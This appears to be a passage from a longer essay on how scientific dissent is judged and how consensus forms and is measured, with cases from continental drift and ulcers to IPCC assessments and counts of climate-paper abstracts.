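In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. South America and Africa fit together well, especially at the edges of their continental shelves, and similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Ancient glaciers had also left marks in India and southern Africa that were easier to explain if those places had once been near the South Pole.

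Critics found mistakes in Wegener's case for continental drift. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also cited measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at tens of metres a year, roughly a thousand times too fast.

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that the lack of a good mechanism doesn't explain why geologists rejected the theory. They had accepted the existence of ice ages long before anyone knew what caused them. By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also suggested a better mechanism for drift, in which slow currents of hot rock carry the continents. American geologists were especially hostile to drift, and Oreskes attributes this largely to their ideas about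 good scientific practice. They thought a geologist should collect observations and weigh several explanations, whereas Wegener seemed to have picked his explanation first. They also had a model of how the crust floats on the rock below, which worked well for surveyors and was hard to reconcile with moving continents.

British physicists reopened the question in the 1950s by studying the magnetism of old rocks. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form, and rocks from Europe and North America implied different positions for the ancient pole unless the continents had moved. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, worked out what magnetic pattern drift should leave on the sea floor. The Earth's field reverses from time to time, so new sea floor that forms at a mid-ocean ridge and spreads outwards should carry matching magnetic stripes on either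 side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 a survey of a ridge in the South Pacific found almost perfectly symmetrical stripes. Most geologists accepted drift within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it and long after his death in 1930.

A geologist in the 1920s could reasonably have been unsure about continental drift. Dismissing it was less reasonable, because a bad explanation of why the continents move is not evidence that they stay still.

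### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in human stomach tissue. He and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, came to believe that this bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most peptic ulcers, which doctors then blamed mainly on acid. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* reports that a meeting of Australasian physicians received their findings sceptically. Marshall recalled that to specialists the idea was like saying the Earth is flat.

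*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reconstructs the history behind specialists' doubts that bacteria caused ulcers. Treatments that reduced acid, including an operation to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, did help patients. Earlier bacteriologists had also blamed the wrong microbes. Edward Rosenow thought that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results, and removing every possible source of infection was impractical.

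In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for spiral bacteria, as two researchers he cited had already pointed out. Radomski and colleagues used text analysis on English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that doctors had largely given up on the bacterial theory already, contrary to the usual story that his study persuaded them to. If so, Miller's account of the ulcer consensus probably gives too much weight to one eminent man's mistake, though Palmer may still have discouraged anyone thinking of returning to the theory.

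Marshall couldn't infect laboratory mice with the bacterium, so he had his own stomach checked and then drank a culture of it. He developed inflammation but not an ulcer, so his experiment supported only part of the claim. Trials supplied better evidence. In 1993, Hentschel and colleagues in Austria reported a trial in which all the patients took an acid-reducing drug and half also took antibiotics. Ulcers came back within a year in 8% of the patients who took antibiotics and 86% of the others. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, about ten years after Warren and Marshall published their main paper.

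Doctors in 1984 were right to want trials before they changed their prescriptions, but their predecessors are harder to defend. According to Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, many histories describe neither the acid theory nor the bacterial theory as having decisive support, or as having been severely refuted, before 1954. A doctor could therefore have treated patients for acid and still thought that someone should keep looking for bacteria. Instead, research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics and claimed great success. Medical journals had reason to distrust claims made without a controlled trial, but the authorities could have arranged one instead of fining him.

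### Infection through the air

In the 1930s the American engineer William Wells distinguished the large droplets an infected person coughs out, which soon fall to the ground, from small ones, which dry out and float. He thought the floating particles could spread disease across a room. He and the physician Richard Riley later piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. The animals caught tuberculosis, but others that breathed the same air after it had passed under ultraviolet light did not.

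Public health experts accepted that tuberculosis was airborne, but continued to think that most respiratory diseases spread through large droplets and touch. This view came partly from Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that infection through the air was rare. Chapin also worried that people who feared airborne infection wouldn't bother to avoid contact with the sick.

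On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter as a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne. Earlier that month, 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington State had become ill, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall within a metre or two. In July the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO soon said that it couldn't rule this out in crowded indoor spaces, and in 2021 it accepted that the virus spreads through the air. By then the dispute over COVID-19 had lasted between one and two years, and almost ninety years had passed since Wells's early work.

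The WHO's advisers had some good reasons to doubt that COVID-19 was airborne. It was much less contagious than measles, the best-known airborne disease, and people were most likely to catch it at close range. Researchers also struggled to collect live virus from the air. But airborne diseases can also spread most easily at close range, because floating particles, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. And tuberculosis is airborne but much less contagious than measles.

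It was unreasonable to state a doubtful claim as fact, and to demand direct proof of airborne spread when there was little direct proof of spread by large droplets. Many guidelines also said that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres float, though much larger ones can stay in the air long enough to be inhaled. Most specialists in airborne particles knew this, so although Morawska and Milton dissented from the consensus in infection control, their view was more or less the consensus in their own field.

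### Dissenters who stayed wrong

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching for a slight brightening of a faint spark. Dozens of scientists, mostly French, said they saw the brightening too, while physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. Blondlot kept reporting the same measurements, which should have been impossible without the prism.

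In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Derjaguin described a new form of water, later called polywater, that formed in very narrow tubes and was thicker and denser than ordinary water. Denis Rousseau, at Bell Labs, found that samples were full of impurities and that his own sweat absorbed infrared light much as polywater did. In 1973 Derjaguin accepted that polywater was just water containing impurities.

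Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a leading expert on the family of viruses that includes HIV. From 1987 he claimed that HIV was harmless and that drug use caused AIDS. British patients with haemophilia provided a good test, because some had caught HIV from contaminated blood products while others had not. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported that, among those with severe haemophilia, about 81 in every 1,000 infected patients were dying each year by 1991–92, compared with about 8 in 1,000 uninfected ones. Duesberg did not change his mind. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, later took such doubts seriously, and his government delayed HIV treatment. Researchers at Harvard estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

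Reputation would have been a poor way to tell which dissenters were right. Blondlot and Duesberg were distinguished in the relevant fields but wrong, while Wegener, a meteorologist, and Marshall, who was still in training, were right. A better sign was whether the evidence grew stronger as measurements improved. Evidence for continental drift came from more and more unrelated sources, and proper trials strengthened the evidence against acid as the main cause of ulcers. Polywater disappeared as chemists cleaned their equipment, and the signs of cold fusion mostly disappeared in better-controlled experiments. But this test only works after someone has made the better measurements.

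### Why the winners are easier to remember

Books and lectures about science mention Wegener far more often than Blondlot, which makes dissent look more successful than it is. Stories about dissenters who were right also tend to exaggerate how badly their colleagues treated them. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whom the establishment had supposedly ridiculed before they were proved right.

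Alexander thought two of the ten fitted the description. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades because he claimed that an enormous flood had carved part of Washington State. Alexander gave half a point each to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites come from space, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar. Arthur Eddington attacked Chandrasekhar's work on collapsing stars, but Chandrasekhar had quiet support from other leading physicists and received many honours.

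The remaining six hardly fitted at all. Svante Arrhenius's examiners doubted his theory that dissolved salts split into charged particles, but the eminent chemist Wilhelm Ostwald was so impressed that he travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Even according to the list, nobody had ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson. Alexander roughly estimated that scientists on the list waited about ten years for recognition, and very rarely as long as thirty.

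This quick check relied partly on short online biographies, and the list's author disputed it. It also can't show how often dissenters are right, because everyone on the list was right. Alexander also points out that people often overestimate how much they are dissenting. He and his friends had thought they were defying a scientific consensus by worrying about advanced AI, until he looked for that consensus and couldn't find it.

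Famous cases could make dissenters seem right far more often than they are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experts reject 1,000 surprising claims, of which 20 are true, and historians later write about 15 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. Then 75% of the dissenters in the history books were right, compared with 2% of all dissenters.

Being ridiculed doesn't improve a dissenter's chances either. If experts ridicule half of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, a ridiculed claim has only about a 1% chance of being true.

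Tests are much more informative. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dissenting claims are true, and that a good test supports 80% of the true claims and, through bad luck or hidden errors, 5% of the false ones. It will support 16 true claims and 49 false ones, so a claim that passes has about a 25% chance of being true. If a second test is just as good and its errors are unrelated to the first's, about 13 of those true claims and 2 or 3 of the false ones will pass it too, and a claim that passes both has about an 84% chance of being true. An outsider would be right to bet against an untested dissenter, but a field that never tests dissenters will miss all 20 true claims.

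### Zollman's model

Researchers usually prefer to work on the idea they think most promising, so a field can stop testing the alternatives too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen even when everyone is honest and reasons well.

In his example, four medical researchers choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They start 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that the new treatment is better, and each works on the one she favours, so only two try the new one. Suppose both get slightly disappointing results, each with a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four have seen both results, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%.

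Now everyone prefers the old treatment, and working on it teaches them nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. This bad luck would occur 16% of the time. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been 56% confident in the new treatment and would have tried it again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs. In each round, every researcher tries her preferred treatment many times, then uses her own results and those of her neighbours in a network to update her confidence by the rules of probability. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two colleagues, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. He ran each simulation 10,000 times and found that complete networks agreed much faster but were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. When he tried every possible network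 of six people, those with fewer links generally did better.

Fewer links help because they slow the spread of misleading results. In a complete network, one unlucky run of poor results can persuade everyone to abandon the new treatment at once. In a ring, somebody usually hasn't heard the bad news and keeps using the treatment, and her later results can win the others back. Wrongly favouring the new treatment tends to correct itself, because people who use it keep collecting data on it. Zollman later used the term transient diversity for disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival ideas and then gives way to agreement, which is the condition that helps.

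### How far the model applies

Zollman's simulated researchers faced a very hard problem, since the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. The table gives its results for ten researchers who each try a treatment 1,000 times a round. The middle column is a simple calculation of how often 1,000 trials would make the better treatment look worse than the old one.

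| Success rate of new treatment | Chance that 1,000 trials mislead | Advantage of the ring over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | Clear |
| 51% | 25% | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

A ring helps little when misleading results are rare, because there are few to keep from spreading. Larger groups also need less protection because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, complete networks found the better one 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings found it every time but took 1,977 rounds, and few fields would wait about 100 times longer to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time.

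Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the theories. They point out that it would be odd to withhold data from scientists precisely when data are scarce. A field could get the same benefit if some researchers stubbornly kept testing the less popular theory, or if everyone demanded more evidence before giving up on a theory. But researchers who are both very stubborn and poorly connected can go on disagreeing for thousands of rounds.

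Their objection is mostly to limiting communication and doesn't weaken the case for transient diversity. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems and that many ways of preserving it delay agreement. He cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for the best solution to a problem sometimes did better when their members knew less about one another's attempts.

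There is less evidence from real science. Zollman's historical example was the ulcer story, in which Palmer's study was the bad result that spread too widely. The example fails if doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory before the study appeared, and Radomski and colleagues suspect that other examples will be hard to find. Zollman's model alone does not justify restricting scientific communication.

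### What to fund in the meantime

An individual researcher who tests an unpopular idea takes most of the risk, while everyone benefits from the result. Researchers will therefore do too little of this work unless somebody pays them to. While a question is unsettled, funders should probably put most of their money into the approaches that look best and reserve a smaller share for serious rivals. If switching topics is expensive, long grants would let a few laboratories stay with a rival approach through some bad results. When reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, a funder could reject the clearly poor ones and choose among the rest by lottery.

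The reserved money should pay for tests, and a dissenter who applies for it should say which result would make her abandon her claim. Wood's trick with the prism cost almost nothing and was more informative than another hundred sightings of N-rays would have been. An unlikely claim can be worth testing if the reward is high enough. If 2% of such claims are true and a reliable test costs $1 million, the tests pay for themselves on average when a true claim is worth more than $50 million. But the funding should stop once the evidence has settled the question, as it had against Duesberg by 1995. Industries can exploit a field that never closes a question, as tobacco companies did by funding research into other causes of lung disease.

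Alignment research produces noisy results, and its rival approaches are hard to tell apart, so it has more reason than most fields to keep several of them going. In Zollman's model, researchers learn which treatment is better by using it, but safety researchers can't yet try their methods on the systems that worry them most. Some of the money reserved for rival approaches should therefore go to people who can devise a test that some of those approaches would fail.

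## How do official assessment bodies reach an agreed statement?

Governments and doctors often have to act before a field has settled its disputes. They can ask an assessment body, a panel of experts, to review the evidence and issue a statement that all its members accept. The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments commission reports on climate change every five to seven years, and scientists write them without pay.

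### One cycle of the IPCC

Each IPCC cycle produces three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. The cycle starts with scoping meetings, where people nominated by governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers draft an outline for each report. The member governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget. *Order of Scientific Assessment* describes this stage as largely closed to the scientists who produce the research.

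Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, and the officers in charge of each report choose among them. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the authors should together represent the range of scientific views, and should normally include at least two people from developing countries. The rules therefore encourage some of the social diversity that Miller wanted from a consensus, although governments nominate many of the candidates.

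Experts review the first draft, and almost anyone who claims relevant expertise can register to review it. Experts and governments review the second draft. Governments then comment on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers, the only part most politicians will read. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), reviewers sent 78,007 comments on the 2021 physical science report, or about 330 for each of its 234 authors. The authors have to reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and editors who did not write the chapter check that the authors have taken the important comments seriously. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies.

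This system is thorough, but it can fail. The 2007 report on the effects of climate change claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Some reviewers had questioned the claim, but the authors did not deal with their comments properly. The IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026) recounts that after journalists publicised this and other errors, the IPCC asked for an outside review, which led it to change how it prepares reports and corrects mistakes.

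In the last stage, government delegates meet the authors for a week or more and go through the summary line by line. Any delegate can object to a sentence, and the authors can refuse a change that their chapters don't support. The governments then accept the full report without debating its wording. According to another IPCC factsheet (2024), authors may afterwards change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, apart from minor corrections. The chapters are made to match the summary because the authors have already agreed that its new wording is sound.

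### Words for probability

A statement that hundreds of people have to accept can easily become so vague that each of them reads it differently, as the delegates in Cairo did with "reproductive rights". The IPCC reduces this risk by using calibrated language, in which certain words have fixed meanings. Its current probability scale is below.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
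| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. They normally give a probability only when their confidence is fairly high. If they have little evidence, they are supposed to write "low confidence" instead of inventing a number.

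No formula turns evidence into one of these terms, so each author team has to use its judgement. Teams assessing the causes of warming have usually chosen a weaker term than their statistics alone would justify, to allow for errors nobody has thought of.

Readers don't always take the words as the authors meant them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that members of the public took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they had the official scale in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

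### Human causation, 1990 to 2021

The IPCC's statements about whether people are warming the climate have become much stronger over six reports.

| Report | Statement about human causation |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be natural, and scientists will probably need at least another decade to detect a human effect clearly |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
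| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

In 1990 scientists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat and that the world had warmed by about half a degree, but they couldn't yet distinguish this warming from the climate's natural ups and downs. To do so, they looked for "fingerprints", patterns that one cause would produce and others would not. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at all heights, for example, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Measurements matched the greenhouse pattern, though damage to the ozone layer also helped to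 cool the stratosphere.

The statistical version of this method treats the observed pattern of warming, y, as a sum:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is the pattern that a climate model produces for one cause, such as greenhouse gases, volcanoes or the sun. Each β is how much researchers have to scale that pattern to fit the observations, and ε is natural variation. If the β for greenhouse gases is clearly above zero, researchers have detected their effect. If it is also close to 1, the effect is about as large as the model predicted. The weak point is ε, because researchers estimate it mostly from models, and a model with too little natural variation would make them overconfident. Several groups therefore doubled the modelled variation and still detected the effect of greenhouse gases.

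The models' fit to observed temperatures improved before the 1995 report, when modellers included sulphate pollution, which reflects sunlight and had hidden some of the warming over industrial regions. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict that the dust and gas would cool the world by about half a degree for a year or two, and they did. By 2007 researchers had found that the oceans were warming in the pattern that greenhouse gases should produce.

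In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy began publishing temperatures of the lower atmosphere, calculated from microwaves detected by satellites. Their record showed almost no warming, and slight cooling for 1979 to 1995, which seemed to conflict with the clear warming measured by thermometers at the surface. If the satellite record was right, either the surface record or the climate models had a serious fault. Sceptics of global warming cited the satellite record for years.

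In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that the satellites were slowly losing height, which changed the angle at which they viewed the atmosphere and made the atmosphere seem to cool. Correcting for this turned a trend of −0.05°C a decade into one of +0.07°C. The satellites had also drifted so that they took readings at a different time of day. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found that this drift had been corrected in the wrong direction by Spencer and Christy, who accepted the error and raised their estimate from about 0.09 to 0.12°C a decade. Other researchers found that sunlight had distorted some of the weather balloon readings that had seemed to support the satellite data.

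A 2006 US government report that Christy helped write concluded that these corrections had removed the serious conflict in the global averages, though some disagreement remained about the tropics. Evidence ended this dispute because Wentz and Mears could check the same raw data and the people who had made the mistake acknowledged it.

The table makes the change in opinion look slightly neater than it was. The 2021 statement expresses certainty about a weaker claim, that people have warmed the climate at all, while the 2013 statement was about whether they were the main cause. The 2021 report's estimates are more informative. They put human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century at 1.07°C and total warming at 1.06°C.

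### Does the search for consensus hide risks?

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by at most 88 cm by 2100. In 2007 it gave a maximum of 59 cm for the 2090s, but it left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to slide into the sea faster, because its scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention away from the most dangerous possibilities. They thought governments now needed a full account of what could go wrong more than they needed agreement.

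Some of the report's authors replied that its summary had mentioned the omission and warned that a larger rise was possible. It had, but a reader who copied the numbers from the table would have missed the warning. The IPCC handled this better in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, and added with low confidence that it couldn't rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres. So a consensus report can include an alarming possibility that experts disagree about, provided the authors state it separately and with a number.

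In 2010 the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore made the more general objection that a panel required to agree may hide its disagreements to protect its authority, much as the geneticists did in 1956. They thought outsiders should put more trust in a panel whose dissenters are visible but still accept that it heard them fairly and can speak for the group. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, the geographer Mike Hulme compares assessment panels with courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority even when the vote is split.

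The IPCC does have rules about dissent. In slides published by the scientists' network ENSSER (2025), IPCC chair Jim Skea cited a requirement that authors record valid views they can't reconcile with the consensus. The IPCC's governing principles (2013) also let governments have their differing views recorded when they approve a report, though Hulme notes that governments have rarely used this option for summaries. The confidence scale shows roughly how much disagreement there is, but not who disagrees or why. Beatty and Moore's objection therefore still partly holds, and the IPCC could answer most of it by publishing short signed dissents.

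Other critics worry about the governments' influence. At the meeting that approved the 1995 summary, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the claim about human influence, and participants spent hours choosing a single adjective, "discernible". In 2014 governments removed figures from a summary that grouped countries by income, because the grouping might have affected how they shared out emissions cuts. In 2023 Finland wanted a summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

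Defenders of government approval argue that a government can't easily dismiss a statement its own delegates approved. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes governments' sense of ownership over the statement as an important part of the IPCC's perceived success. Governments also tend to add more text than they remove. Recent summaries grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval.

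The authors' veto makes it much harder for a government to insert a false claim than to weaken or delete a true one. Readers can therefore treat the summary as a minimum that even reluctant governments accept, and look in the chapters for what it omits. For example, the income figures that governments removed from the summary in 2014 stayed in the full report.

### The present deadlock

Governments can also delay the reports. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and in March 2026 the IPCC (2026) still planned to end it with an overall report in 2029. But governments haven't agreed when to publish the three main reports. The scientists in charge proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change that November. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) calls the dispute unprecedented in the IPCC's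 history. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Reuters that governments usually approve such schedules within minutes.

Saudi Arabia and India have proposed publishing the physical science report in May 2028 and the other two reports in April and July 2029. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes their argument that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that a short schedule would make it harder for scientists and officials from poorer countries to take part. Small island states and many richer countries suspect that oil producers want the reports to miss the 2028 review. Both sides may have a point, since Kenya also wants more time and has much less reason than Saudi Arabia to protect oil.

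The United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, has left. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum published in the Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every UN member, according to ABC Color's *Grupo sobre el cambio climático se da por informado de decisión* (2026). The US could therefore return whenever it liked. Its absence affects the IPCC's funding more than its membership, because the IPCC depends on voluntary contributions.

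In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree a budget or, for the sixth time, a schedule. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December they approved the 2027 budget and put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March. Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and said its work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 review only if governments settled the schedule by the end of 2026. Governments missed that deadline, so at least one report will probably come too late.

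If governments can't reach consensus on a procedural matter, the IPCC's principles let them use the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. Governments have so far preferred delay, perhaps because countries that lost a vote would find the reports easier to reject.

### Panels of outsiders

Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held about 160 conferences on medical questions, such as who should be screened for breast cancer, through its Consensus Development Program. Each panel had roughly a dozen members, who worked like a jury. The organisers excluded government employees and anyone who had taken a public position on the question. Specialists presented evidence for about two days, and the panel wrote its statement overnight. The next day it read out the draft, took comments and held a press conference.

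The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015) that many of these conferences came at the wrong time. Most, including the 1994 panel on antibiotics for ulcers, met after researchers had already agreed. Such a panel could still be useful if it persuaded ordinary doctors to change what they did. But a 1987 study of the early conferences found that they had little effect on medical practice, even when doctors had heard of them.

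Other panels met before there was enough evidence to settle their questions. In 2010, one looked for ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease and found no firm evidence for any of them. Saying so was honest and probably helped to direct research.

In January 1997 another panel considered whether women in their forties should have regular mammograms. Trials suggested a small benefit at most, and the panel concluded that each woman should decide for herself. Two members dissented. The director of the National Cancer Institute said he was shocked, and the US Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting screening. Two months later the institute recommended regular mammograms for women in this age group. The panel's independence did not protect its conclusion, because the public dispute was partly about how to weigh a small chance of saving a life against false alarms, a question on which the panel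 had no special authority.

The NIH ended the program in 2013, when other organisations were already reviewing medical evidence. The program's jury design made its panels fairer than a group of committed specialists might have been. But the panels had to base their decisions on the evidence they heard, and they had only a few days to understand a technical field.

### A treaty that came before the science

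In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which none of the models had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others blamed air currents or the sun.

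On 16 September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On the same day, a NASA research aircraft flew from Chile into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply wherever a reactive form of chlorine rose. This evidence convinced most scientists that CFCs were to blame.

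The Montreal Protocol required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments could then tighten the limits on gases already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. In 2022 the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

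Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives much of the credit to the technology panel. Its members were mostly engineers from companies that used CFCs, an obvious conflict of interest, but they were answering questions they could test. For example, electronics firms had insisted they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards, until engineers showed that a solvent made from orange peel could do the job. Once one company had replaced CFCs in its own factory, others found it hard to claim that nobody could.

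CFCs were unusually easy to phase out because a small number of companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace. Still, the treaty shows that governments can agree on what to do before scientists agree on the cause, if they also arrange to change their decision when the evidence improves.

### Creating agreement or recording it

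The IPCC mostly recorded agreement that scientists had already reached about the causes of warming. Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that he was 99% certain the warming was not natural, but the IPCC waited until other scientists had evidence they found convincing. The IPCC also created agreement among governments by giving them wording they could all use. It might have influenced scientists too, since many of them time their research for its next report.

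An assessment body can do harm if the agreement it produces outlasts the reasons for it. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel had results from only two modelling groups and added a margin for error. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, narrowed it slightly in 2007, and returned to it in 2013. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and his colleagues called the range an "anchor" that kept the policy debate steady, and found that experts had kept the same numbers while changing what they meant by them.

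In 2020 a group of 25 scientists outside the IPCC made the range much narrower. They combined evidence from past climates, recent warming and the behaviour of clouds, and concluded that the figure was probably between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. Charney's range had been roughly right, but outsiders could infer little about the quality of the evidence from how long the range had lasted.

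An assessment body can speed up agreement when the evidence already exists but people haven't put it together, or when it can send its members to find a missing fact, as the ozone treaty's engineers did. If the evidence doesn't exist, as with many questions about advanced AI, a panel can still list what its members disagree about and what would change their minds. The NIH's juries rarely had time to do this. The IPCC has the time but gives its authors little reason to do it.

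## How can agreement among scientists be measured?

An IPCC report states what a few hundred chosen authors could agree on, which may not match what other climate scientists think. Researchers have tried to measure agreement across the wider field by counting the papers on each side of a question, surveying scientists, and studying which papers cite which.

### Counting papers

Naomi Oreskes, the historian of continental drift, published the best-known early count in 2004. She read the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". None rejected the view that people were causing most of the recent warming. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, 75% supported it, and the rest took no position.

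John Cook, who ran a website that answered climate sceptics, organised a much larger count. He thought people would be more willing to act on climate change if they knew how far scientists agreed about it. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) covered 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated how far each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, without seeing who had written it. At first, their ratings differed about a third of the time. They could then reconsider, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements.

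The volunteers judged that 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain about it and 7,930 took no position. The percentage that endorsed it depends on which of these groups are included in the total.

| Abstracts counted as agreeing | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All that endorsed human-caused warming (3,896) | Those that took a position, including the uncertain ones (4,014) | 97.1% |
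| All that endorsed human-caused warming (3,896) | All abstracts (11,944) | 32.6% |
| All that did not reject it (11,866) | All abstracts (11,944) | 99.3% |
| Those that said people caused more than half of the warming (64) | All abstracts (11,944) | 0.5% |

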